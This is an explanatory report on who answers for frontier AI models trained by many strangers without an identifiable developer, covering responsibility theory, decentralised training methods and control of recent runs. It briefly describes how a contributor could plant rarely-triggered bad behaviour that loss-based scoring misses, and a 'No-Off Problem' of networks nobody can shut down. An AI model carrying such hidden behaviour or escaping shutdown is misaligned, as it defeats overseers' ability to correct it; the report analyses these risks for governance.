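# Who is accountable for the safety of a frontier-scale AI model with no identifiable developer

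## What does it mean for an AI model to have no identifiable developer?

A model has no identifiable developer when nobody can name a person or organisation that made it and answers for it. Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Companies have built them so far because they take so much money and hardware to build, and lawmakers have written safety rules with such a company in mind. The company tests the model and reports what goes wrong. Regulators can fine the company, and people harmed by the model can sue it.

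Every frontier model today has an identifiable developer. Some much smaller models come closer to having none, because strangers can now train a language model together over the internet. A few of these projects use what the field calls permissionless training, in which anyone who follows the protocol can join without approval or an identity check. If frontier models are ever trained this way, regulators may be unable to find a responsible company.

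### How a model is made, and what falls to its maker

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units, and together they determine what the model writes in reply to a piece of text. Anyone with a full copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers arrive at those numbers. They first collect a huge body of text and clean it, filtering out duplicates, harmful material and sometimes examples of dangerous knowledge. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text. The training software adjusts the weights after each batch to make the predictions slightly better, and this continues for weeks or months on tens or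 hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal but does not yet work well as an assistant. Developers turn it into one through post-training, in which they show the model examples of good answers, reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. The model also learns to refuse harmful requests at this stage. Developers alternate post-training with evaluation, which tests what the model can do and how it behaves. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

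A developer can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights and let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Nobody can recall an open-weight model. Users can also remove its safeguards more easily and run it where no one is monitoring them.

Seven jobs fall to the developer along the way:

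1. Choosing the data, and so deciding what the model gets to read about, say, pathogens.
2. Testing for dangerous abilities. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.
3. Safety post-training, including the training to refuse.
4. Securing the weights against theft.
5. Reporting incidents once people are using the model.
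6. Answering to regulators, who may want documents, explanations or changes.
7. Paying damages.

Much of this was still voluntary when the experts wrote, though a few legal regimes had begun to require parts of it. The jobs differ in who else could do them. Anyone with the weights, enough hardware and the skill can test a finished model or train it further, but no one can change the data used in a completed training run. The last two jobs require a person or firm that an agency or court can find.

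### Many sites or many parties

Two quite different developments have loosened the tie between a model and a single data centre, and people often use the same word for both. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, proposed to keep them apart. Distributed training, in their usage, spreads a run across several distant sites while one central organisation coordinates it. Decentralised training draws its computing power from a community of contributors and has no central coordinator. Their grid sorts runs by how many parties contribute and how many places the computers stand in:

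| | One site | Many sites |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralised training (xAI's Grok 3) | Distributed training (OpenAI's GPT-4.5) |
| **Many parties** | No known example | Decentralised training (Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1) |

The need for electricity pushes large companies to train models across many sites. The biggest training runs already drew well over 100 megawatts when Kryś and colleagues wrote, and it is hard to find several gigawatts in one place. Using more sites does not change who is accountable, since OpenAI is the developer of GPT-4.5 regardless of how many buildings the chips were in.

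The mix-up matters because reassurance about one kind of training can be mistaken for reassurance about the other. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* mostly uses "decentralized" to mean a single company training across several data centres. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears of governments losing track were overstated, since only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a frontier run, even one spread across multiple locations. That is a good reason to think governments can find the owner of a distributed run, but it is much weaker evidence about who would answer for a model trained by thousands of separate owners.

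However, the grid counts only the parties that supply computers. For accountability, the coordinator matters more, because it writes the training code, chooses the data and settings, and can start, change or stop the run. INTELLECT-1 had many contributors but also a coordinator, the startup Prime Intellect, so it does not really meet the definition it is used to illustrate. Kryś and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that no training protocol is fully decentralised yet. They also distinguish two ways a network can stay centralised. In algorithmic centralisation, a single server merges everybody's updates to the model. In operational centralisation, an organisation tells each machine what to do and oversees the whole network. A regulator would care mostly about operational centralisation, since an organisation could still run a network that has no central server.

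### Three situations that people confuse

**A leaked or anonymous model.** A company may train a model in the ordinary way, and then a thief posts the weights online or the company itself uploads them under a false name. After a leak, everyone may still know who built the model. The developer chose the data and may have done all the testing, but it no longer controls the copies. After an anonymous release, the public doesn't know who the developer is, though an investigator might find evidence that identifies it.

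Some models have many contributors but a known coordinator. One is INTELLECT-1, which has about 10 billion weights. Its contributors' machines stood on different continents, but Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* reported that people could take part only through Prime Intellect's own platform, by paying around $20 an hour to rent Nvidia chips that the company had selected. These contributors decided very little. Covenant-72B, a far larger model whose contributors needed no approval, also had a named organiser.

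A model built by many contributors with no coordinator never had a developer to identify. This is the full form of the problem, and the clearest account of it is *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, in which Long (2024), writing from the startup Pluralis Research, proposes building such a system. People would contribute computing power in exchange for part-ownership of the model. The network would split the weights across participants' machines so that no one ever held a complete copy. Using the model would require credentials that participants earn during training and can pass on to others, and changing it would require their collective agreement.

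Long acknowledges that the most significant long-term risk of his design is what he calls the "No-Off Problem". A handful of people can cut the power to a data centre, but the model in his network keeps running as long as enough participants stay online to hold all its pieces, and they have a financial reason to stay. He still concludes that decentralisation lowers the overall danger from frontier models, because the data and training method would be public, power would not be concentrated in one company, and a malicious user could not quietly retrain a private copy. The last point depends on weights that nobody can extract, and Long left the technical details of that for later work. Openness would help outsiders find out what had gone wrong, but it would not give anyone the duty to fix it.

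Later writers have repeated the worry more than they have tested it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that peer-to-peer training leaves a regulator no single point of control. It cites Kryś and colleagues, who wrote of "no obvious point of accountability or intervention" and in turn cite Long. All three base their arguments on how such a network would work, without a finished example to examine. There is still no example at the frontier. An October 2026 report by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen for the Decentralization Research Center, based on 36 interviews with people building or studying alternatives to concentrated AI, found that frontier-scale training remains concentrated.

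In practice the three situations overlap. CrowdGPT is a small project that trains a model on computing power from volunteers. It has a coordinator, but the citation on the model's page names a single author by a handle, Vxtzq (2026), so the project also partly resembles an anonymous release. Psyche's maker, Nous Research, is a known startup that has in effect handed part of the coordinator's job to software. Its *Democratizing AI* explains that coordination happens on the Solana blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, to make the network fault-tolerant and "censorship-resistant".

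How clearly a training run has an identifiable developer depends less on what its organisers call it than on who wrote the protocol's code, who can change the run midway and who can stop it. Somebody always wrote the code, but it is far from obvious that this makes them the developer of whatever strangers later train with it, particularly if they can no longer change or stop the run.

### The problem of many hands

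Philosophers studied a version of this problem long before language models existed. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) calls it the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's actions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual responses were to blame the most senior official or to blame everyone collectively. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility and preferred to ask what each person had caused and whether they had acted freely and knowingly.

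Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. She found it at four levels, according to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote. No one person in a software company makes all the decisions. Separate groups of engineers write separate modules, often on top of outsiders' code. Finished programs depend on other programs, and the hardware may also be at fault. Machine learning adds another layer, because developers build on pretrained models that are already the work of many hands. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless consider tracing the resulting harms a technical challenge that people can meet.

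A shared training run could record whose computer processed which batch of text, so contributions may be traceable. But it is odd to blame a contributor for the result if they did not choose the batch or see what it did to the model.

Contributors can also argue that their own part made no difference. Kryś and colleagues describe networks that reorganise themselves and carry on with a replacement when a machine drops out, so nearly every contributor could truthfully say that the run would have finished without them. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" because if it clears one person, it clears everyone. He counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have required it in the absence of other sufficient acts. By this test contributors are part of the cause, but they may not be at fault. Thompson holds that ignorance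 excuses people unless it is deliberate or negligent, and someone who lends a graphics card to a training run has little chance of foreseeing abilities that surprise specialists.

Thompson accepts that some harms exceed what the individuals involved could fairly answer for, even when their shares of responsibility are added together. For those harms, he proposes appointing overseers in advance, giving them independence and knowledge of the organisation, and holding them to account if they fail to fix its defects. This is a sensible remedy for an oil company or a ministry, but it requires an organisation in which somebody has the authority to appoint the overseers. Thompson and Nissenbaum both worried that individual responsibility would be hard to trace inside institutions, but those institutions could at least be identified, whereas a training run without a coordinator has no institution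 behind it.

### Four things that "accountable" can mean

Part of the difficulty is that "responsibility" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that it overlaps with accountability, liability, blameworthiness, causality and the duties of a role. For AI models, it helps to separate four meanings: causing the harm, having a duty to prevent it, having to explain one's actions, and having to pay compensation.

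When a model has an ordinary developer, that company usually carries all four kinds of responsibility, so the differences between them are hard to see until a leak. Suppose a thief publishes a company's weights and a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's computers. The criminal caused the harm, with the thief's help. The company had the duty to guard the weights, and a regulator will want an explanation from it. The hospital will seek compensation from whoever can pay.

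An older edition of a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that people often conflate responsibility with liability, and that Nissenbaum and others tried to turn attention back to answerability. The political scientist Mark Bovens gives a precise definition of answerability, which Cooper and colleagues adopt. Under his definition, an actor is accountable when it has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to a forum, such as an agency, a court or an oversight committee, which can question it, judge it and perhaps impose sanctions. One then has to settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances.

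A party can be accountable without having caused anything. Cooper and colleagues point out that a society may designate someone as accountable because they are wealthy, can give an explanation or hold a senior position. Legislators similarly assign duties to a defined role, such as the "provider" in the EU's AI Act, which is roughly the party that develops a model or has it developed and places it on the market.

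When no one coordinates a training run, each of many people contributes only slightly to any harm the model causes. The duty to prevent harm normally comes with a role that nobody holds in this case. Contributors cannot explain choices they did not make, although public code and data would let outsiders reconstruct some of those choices. Few contributors could pay for a serious accident. Solving one of these problems may leave the others unsolved. For example, a compensation fund could pay every victim in full without anyone having explained what happened.

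## How can strangers train one large model together, and how large can it get?

Strangers can train a large model together if each of them works alone for a while and then sends the others a compressed record of what changed. Covenant-72B is the largest known model trained this way without anyone approving the contributors. It has about 72 billion weights and performs roughly as well as a model Meta released in 2023. Training it took around a thousandth of the computing power used to train the largest company models of late 2025.

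### Why ordinary training needs fast links

A frontier model trains on thousands of chips at once. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and reads different text. After each batch of text, every group calculates a gradient, a list with one number per weight showing how to change that weight to improve the predictions. The groups average their gradients and all apply the same change, so the copies stay identical. The gradient is as large as the model, and the groups have to exchange it after every batch.

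This works inside a data centre, where chips in one machine exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second and separate machines exchange tens of gigabytes per second, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) in *Agora*. Home connections usually carry a few hundred megabits per second at best, which is at least a thousand times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates the training time for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days, and the run's roughly 235,000 exchanges would take about 5,000 years.

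Besides slow links, strangers training a model together have to cope with machines that fail or leave. Every group has to finish a step before any group can start the next, so one broken chip holds up the rest. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta owned or controlled the machines, so it could swap in a spare and restart from the last saved copy. Strangers leave without warning, and a run that restarted every time somebody left would make little progress.

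### Working alone between exchanges

The standard remedy is to exchange changes less often. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, adapts an older technique, federated averaging, to language models. Every group of chips starts from the same weights and trains on its own share of the text for several hundred steps without contacting the others. It then subtracts its new weights from the old ones to get a pseudo-gradient, which captures its total change over those steps. The groups average their pseudo-gradients, apply the average to the shared model and repeat. They also add momentum, which carries over part of the direction from earlier rounds.

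In the main experiment, eight groups trained a model with 150 million weights and exchanged changes every 500 steps. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 15.02. Ordinary training with the same amount of data and time reached 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. Ordinary training reached 14.72 when it made eight times as many updates, but that took eight times as long. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

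The models were tiny, with 60 to 400 million weights, and using more than eight groups brought little further gain. Drawing on a later study of the same method, Epoch AI estimated that averaging across eight groups instead of training with one was like losing a third of the computing power. Extending that trend suggests that 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computation as a data centre to reach the same quality, though nobody has tried training with that many.

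DiLoCo makes exchanges less frequent, but each message is still as large as the model. With 72 billion weights at 32 bits each, a message is 288 gigabytes, which would take more than ten hours to upload at 60 megabits per second.

### Sending one number in 64

SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, also shrinks the message. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, and Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) described how they applied it to the larger model in *Covenant-72B*. In the description of a round below, θ stands for the shared weights at the start, R for the number of contributors, and r for any one of them.

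1. Contributor r copies θ and trains it for 30 steps on its own share of the text, which gives new weights θᵣ. The pseudo-gradient is the difference: Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.
2. The contributor adds what it did not send in earlier rounds. It keeps these leftovers in a store eᵣ and shrinks them by 5% each round, so β = 0.95: cᵣ = β·eᵣ + Δᵣ.
3. It compresses the total. Top-k keeps only the k largest entries in each block, ignoring their signs, and Q rounds each of them to one of four levels: mᵣ = Q(Top-k(cᵣ)).
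4. It stores whatever the compression removed for next time: new eᵣ = cᵣ − mᵣ.
5. Everyone downloads the messages, averages them and updates the shared model: new θ = θ − α·(m₁ + … + m_R)/R. The step size α was 1 for most of the run, and the team lowered it to 0.65 after progress stalled.

SparseLoCo divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and keeps 64 values from each. Each value takes 2 bits, because it can have four levels, and its position in the block takes another 12, because 2¹² is 4,096, so each block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 values at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. For the whole model, each contributor uploads about 2 gigabytes per round instead of 288.

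A model can learn even when contributors withhold 63 of every 64 changes, because they store what they don't send and add it to later changes. Suppose training pushes a certain weight by the same tiny amount every round, never enough on its own to make the top 64. The unsent amount builds up in the store, towards 20 times the original push, until it is large enough to send. Engineers call this error feedback.

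Error feedback also replaces DiLoCo's momentum. Sarfi and colleagues found that simply adding Top-k compression to DiLoCo made the model much worse. But when they kept the momentum separately on each machine and deleted its largest entries after every round, the loss (the prediction error that training is meant to reduce) rose only from 2.760 to 2.761. A store of past changes with the largest entries removed is nearly the same as the error-feedback store, so a single store can serve as both.

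They compared the methods on a model with 512 million weights, using eight groups of chips and 10 billion text tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads:

| Method | Final loss | Size of each message | Exchanges | Total sent per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.69 | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | about 2,500 GB |
| DiLoCo | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | about 84 GB |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3.1% of values | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 | about 2.8 GB |
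| SparseLoCo, sending 0.8% of values | 2.79 | 5 MB | 163 | about 0.9 GB |

The Covenant-72B training run sent 1.6% of its values, a share between those of the two SparseLoCo settings. Nobody has trained a 72-billion-weight model on the same data both by sending all the values and by sending only a fraction, so the effect on quality at that size is unknown.

In each round of the Covenant-72B run, contributors trained for 20 minutes and spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging results, so their chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. Each exchange took 8.3 minutes for INTELLECT-1, an earlier and much smaller model from Prime Intellect. Lidin and colleagues report the 70-second average for connections limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, but this is hard to reconcile with the size of the messages. At those speeds, uploading one 2-gigabyte message would take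 nearly two and a half minutes, and downloading 19 others would take about ten. The real connections were probably faster, so the run is weak evidence of what a household could do.

Each contributor needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips rather than home hardware, and held a full copy of the model. At least 70 participants contributed over the run. Each round was limited to 20 participants and averaged 16.9. Participants exchanged files through Cloudflare's cloud storage, so they never had to connect to each other directly.

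### Scoring contributions from strangers

An open run has to separate useful work from junk, since a stranger may send random numbers or copy someone else's upload to collect a reward. Covenant-72B did this with a scoring system called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues had first tried Gauntlet on a model with 1.2 billion weights, paying contributors in the project's cryptocurrency (*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, 2025).

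A participant called a validator measures the model's loss on a small random sample of text, applies one contribution and measures the loss again:

score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − s·Δᵣ, D)

Here L is the loss, D is the sample and s is a small step size. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. A harmful or meaningless update usually raises the loss and gets a negative score.

A copied update would pass this test, so Gauntlet also assigns every contributor its own text to train on in each round. The validator checks whether the contributor's update improves the model more on the assigned text than on random text. An honest update should, because it came from training on the assigned text, while a copied one should not. Gauntlet keeps a running average of the results. In the Covenant-72B run, contributors whose updates helped more on random text received a negative score.

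The validator cannot test every contributor in every round (in the first run it tested five at a time), and raw scores vary a lot between rounds. Gauntlet therefore uses only the order of the scores, which it feeds into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games. A contributor who regularly beats the others gets a higher rating even if the validator tests them only occasionally. Gauntlet multiplies this rating by the contributor's running average from the assigned-text test to get an overall score, which determines payment and whose work enters the model. In simulations, the rating rose for a contributor who processed twice as much text and fell for one whose model was three rounds behind.

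Checks that take less computation run on more contributors. They catch late or malformed files and copies of the model that have fallen out of sync, and each failure cuts the contributor's running average score by a quarter. The remaining danger is that an enormous update swamps everyone else's the first time it is included. For Covenant-72B, the software rescaled each contribution relative to the median size so that no one could dominate the average.

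Lidin and colleagues accept that Gauntlet may miss some malicious behaviour. The larger gap for safety is that the score measures only how well the model predicts text. It doesn't test whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, or whether it would refuse to. An update that improved predictions and also made the model more dangerous would earn a reward. If a contributor trained the model to behave badly only in rare circumstances, its loss on a random sample of web text would hardly change.

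Gauntlet also gives the organisers only partial control over the training data. Contributors to the first run could adapt the training script and train on more text than it called for, and the system was meant to reward them for doing so. The organisers could only estimate that the model was trained on between 100 and 200 billion tokens. The assigned-text test can show that a contributor used the right text but cannot rule out that they used other text too.

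### Splitting the model between machines

SparseLoCo requires every contributor to have enough hardware for the whole model. Agora, a system from Pluralis Research, avoids this by splitting the model up. It implements part of a design Long proposed in 2024, in which no participant would ever hold a complete copy.

Avraham and colleagues used Agora to train Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion weights. They split its 32 layers into seven consecutive stages and assigned several machines to each. Text passes through one machine per stage, in order, and the corrections travel back along the same route. A program called a trainer passes the intermediate results between stages. It favours faster machines and skips any that have failed, so the run can continue when contributors leave.

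The intermediate results would normally be far too large to send quickly between machines. One 4,096-token passage produces about 671 megabits at every boundary between stages, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. The designers built the model so that these results always fit a much smaller shared pattern. A machine can then send about 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120, and the next machine can reconstruct the full set exactly.

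The weights on machines working on the same stage also diverge, because each machine updates its own copy. Every 20 steps, the machines average 5% of the weights while training continues. They average a different 5% each time, so averaging every weight once takes 400 steps.

The run lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, and covered 500 billion text tokens. Outsiders contributed 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards, and about 60 were connected at a time. Machines joined 669 times and dropped out 607 times. Per unit of rated computing power, the system processed text 63% as fast as a data-centre cluster with Nvidia H100 chips.

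The final model's loss was slightly worse than that of a comparison model trained on a dedicated cluster. The comparison model used the same compression and trained for less than half as many steps. The comparison shows that slow and unreliable machines did little harm to the model's quality. Because both runs used compression, we can't tell from it how much compression reduced quality.

The claim that nobody held the full weights was true of the outside contributors, who could join only the five middle stages, but Pluralis could assemble all the weights. The company itself ran the first and last stages, which made up about 30% of the rated computing power, and it had machines in every middle stage. Its machines also saved regular copies of the model to cloud storage.

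Avraham and colleagues argue that splitting a model across machines gets easier as the model grows. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data the machines send each other but quadruples the calculation they do, which leaves more time to send each piece of data. But a bigger model may also need more stages, and each one adds another trip across the internet. The researchers have not yet shown that the system works on a model much larger than 8.6 billion weights.

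### How large the runs have been

The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For each token, a model performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and another four to work out how to correct the weights. Six times the number of weights times the number of tokens is therefore a good estimate of the total. For Covenant-72B, this is 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

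The same formula gives the other figures below, except for Pluralis-8B, where the team measured the total. Nous Research trained the Consilience model on its Psyche network. Marin is an open project rather than a pooled one, and is included for comparison.

| Model | Weights | Text tokens | Compute in FLOP | Source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved contributors |
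| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Open to anyone with the hardware |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | Pluralis and outside contributors |
| Marin (2026) | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | A donation of computing power |

Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced the Marin run in September, and pretraining is due to finish on 1 December. Only 23 billion of the model's weights are active for any one text token, so only those count in the formula. A single gift from the foundation of Jen-Hsun Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori was enough to plan a run with about five times the compute of Covenant-72B. Evidently, large open models can also be trained without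 pooling chips from strangers, and so far that has been more productive.

Covenant-72B performs about as well as expected for its size and compute. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, it scored 67.1%, while Meta's LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6% and INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it scored 80.6%, below LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%. A short final phase of training on better data, including examples of instructions and answers, raised its MMLU score from 62.5% and put it ahead of LLaMA-2-70B on that test.

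Lidin and colleagues present these results as evidence that an open run can match a data centre, and they seem right for a model of this size. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. In March 2026, Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter on AI research, that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but it now looked a bit old-fashioned. He estimated that it was trained on about 160 chips, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a frontier model.

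### Whether pooled training can reach the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Pooled runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs were growing about fivefold. If both trends held, pooled training would catch up around the middle of 2031.

Epoch AI thought much larger runs were feasible despite slow connections, because there were enough ways to save bandwidth even though it expected some to fail at scale or in combination. INTELLECT-1 had used only two fairly basic ones, and stronger compression could in theory allow a model eight times as large. A model that size should also be trained on about eight times as much text, so the run could use 64 times the compute.

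It gave reasons to doubt that a pooled project could find enough chips. The world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s at the time, and the largest data centres held less than 2% of them. Plenty of hardware therefore existed elsewhere, but a pooled project could attract only a small part of it. The largest active network, which was training Covenant-72B, ran at about one three-hundredth of the speed of a frontier data centre.

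Epoch AI used two older projects to estimate how far such networks might grow. The first was Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, it could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. The second was Bitcoin, whose network uses about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy a gigawatt data centre that could train a model with about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which was still frontier scale in late 2025. From these cases, Epoch AI concluded that pooled networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, but probably would not reach the frontier this decade.

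The Bitcoin comparison seems generous to imitator networks of this kind, because it is about money rather than usable machines. Bitcoin miners use specialised chips that cannot train a language model, and they invest because they can sell what they mine. A training network would have to offer a similar return while competing for chips with companies that can use them more efficiently in their own data centres.

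Compute has grown more slowly in the runs since then. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, whose technical report had appeared 15 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, about the same as at the frontier, so at that rate the gap would not close. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and one well-funded project could change the picture. But the later Pluralis-8B run used only about a fifteenth as much compute as Covenant-72B. The Covenant-72B run also had fewer participants than expected at times, and the team had to extend the training schedule to reach its target.

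The largest training runs have presumably grown as well. If their compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs of late 2026 would use around 5,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. This is a projection, since companies rarely publish the figures, but it would have to be too high by a very large factor for any known pooled run to be close.

### Starting from a model that already exists

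Strangers who want a capable model can post-train an existing one instead of pretraining their own. Companies already publish the weights of models much stronger than Covenant-72B, and post-training one of those is far cheaper than pretraining a new one. The post-training that turned Covenant-72B into a chat assistant used 14.8 billion text tokens, about 1.3% as many as pretraining. The team did that stage itself, outside the open network.

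Some kinds of post-training also suit slow connections better. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is most of the work, and separate machines can do it without constant communication. They can even use a copy of the model that is a few updates old. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, using attempts from more than 800 machines to improve QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model. The machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. Prime Intellect returned to a centralised setup for INTELLECT-3, a larger successor.

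A small project may not need a network. Clark describes PostTrainBench, a test in which AI agents had ten hours and a single H100 chip to improve small open-weight models. The best agent in early 2026 raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, below the 51.1% reached by versions that the models' original makers had post-trained. Six months earlier, the best agent had reached only 9.9%.

Post-training cannot easily supply everything that a model missed in pretraining, so the final model depends heavily on the one a company chose to release. That company is still easy to name, but the post-training, which determines what the model refuses to do, may have no identifiable developer.

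## Who was in charge of the runs carried out so far?

A company or a publicly known individual has been in charge of every large shared training run so far. They wrote the code, set the rules and could change them midway, though contributors were sometimes anonymous. Contributors had the most freedom in the open contest that produced the model Teutonic-I in the summer of 2026, but the organisers still chose the text on which models competed. The first listed author of Teutonic-I is Jacob Steeves, co-founder of Bittensor, the network that hosted the contest.

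### Who did what

"Permissionless" describes only how contributors join a run. A coordinator can also control a run through its code, data, scoring, file storage and final release. In the table, most details of Covenant-72B and the approved runs come from Lidin and colleagues, and those of Pluralis-8B from Avraham and colleagues. The details of Teutonic-I come from dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the model's download page on the repository Hugging Face.

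| Run | Code and data | Contributors, and who judged their work | Files and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | Approved, and joined through the company's platform | Published by Prime Intellect |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | Prime Intellect, starting from the existing QwQ-32B | More than 800 machines, which produced attempts for the model to learn from | Published by Prime Intellect |
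| Consilience (2025) | Nous Research | Approved | Published by the Psyche Foundation |
| Gauntlet trial, 1.2 billion weights (2025) | Covenant AI's team and Steeves; contributors could adapt the script | Anyone; a validator scored the work | Exchanged through cloud storage |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI | Anyone with the hardware; a validator picked up to 20 per round | Exchanged through Cloudflare; published by Covenant AI |
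| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Pluralis Research | Anyone whose machine passed the company's checks | Saved by Pluralis in cloud storage |
| Teutonic-I (2026) | Rules and test text from the organisers; training code and data from each contributor | Anyone; validators compared each entry with the current best model | Published by the account dendriteholdings |
| Project Tapestry (planned) | Working groups of the AI Alliance | Members of a consortium | Merged centrally |

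It is easy to see who was in charge of the approved runs. Prime Intellect announced INTELLECT-1 with a list of partners supplying computing power, including Hugging Face and the AI company Arcee. At its peak, the run used 112 H100 chips across about 14 sites. Nous Research handed some of the coordination of Consilience to software on a public ledger, but somebody still had to decide whose machines could join.

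### Hobbyists at home

People often picture a permissionless run as hobbyists lending their home computers. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post by the blockchain services company BlockEden.xyz, credited Covenant-72B to "a few dozen anonymous miners on home internet connections", using Bittensor's term for contributors. It also reported that Nvidia's chief executive had compared the run to Folding@home.

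The comparison is misleading because each contributor needed at least eight data-centre chips. They may well have been anonymous, but they were probably businesses or people renting servers rather than hobbyists.

The reported figure of "more than 70" people covers the whole run. At any one time, an average of 24.4 participants were submitting work, and the validator accepted work from 16.9 of them. Lidin and colleagues reached the figure of 70 by counting the ID numbers on Bittensor's public ledger. They call it a minimum, since an ID can pass from one owner to another. But the count could also be too high, because one owner can hold several IDs. The scoring system penalises copied work, but a company with three servers could do separate, honest work on each under three IDs. Nobody has established how many separate owners there were.

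Covenant AI made the decisions that shaped the model. It chose the training text, prepared it and put it online for contributors to download, and it changed the settings twice during training. *Checkpoint One*, an early progress report from Templar Research, says the team designed the run to allow comparison with models trained in data centres.

The second change reduced the size of the update step after progress stalled, and it shows how a coordinator can direct people it has never approved. Anyone who ignored the change would have ended up with a different model from everyone else, and the validator gave lower scores to copies that were out of sync. Contributors could leave, but they had to follow the company's settings to keep earning.

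The validator was another point of control because it selected whose updates entered the model. Lidin and colleagues explain how it scored contributions but do not name its operator. Contributors also had to keep their updates in Cloudflare storage accounts and share the access details. Cloudflare could have closed those accounts, and an investigator could have asked the company who held them.

### The Authorizer

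Pluralis-8B fits the hobbyist picture better, since most of the outside machines had consumer graphics cards. But every machine had to go through the Authorizer, a single service run by Pluralis Research. Avraham and colleagues describe how it admitted them:

1. The owner signs in and asks to join. The Authorizer can check that the machine has enough memory, a fast enough connection and an unaltered copy of the company's software. The team set the minimum speed at 200 megabits per second.
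2. Accepted machines wait in a queue, because too many arriving at once could destabilise the network. The Authorizer decides which part of the model each one will work on.
3. It then gives the machine a signed digital credential that soon expires.
4. Other machines check the signature for themselves and refuse to connect to anyone without a valid credential.
5. The machine has to renew its credential regularly. To expel a contributor, the company simply declines to renew it.

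Pluralis could change the entry requirements during the run, and it could bar a single machine or every machine belonging to one account. A separate program recorded which machines were present and when. An investigator would therefore have had a list of accounts to start from, though an account did not have to carry anyone's legal name.

Pluralis calls the run permissionless because anyone could apply, which is a looser meaning than joining without approval or an identity check. Avraham and colleagues write that no single entity "owns or orchestrates the cluster", but they concede that the run "was not decentralized" and needed particular Pluralis machines. Only the company's machines averaged the weights, because a contributor who left halfway through could have spoiled the result. The company also ran the first and last stages of the model, so it could have ended the run by switching off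 its own computers.

### The break-up of April 2026

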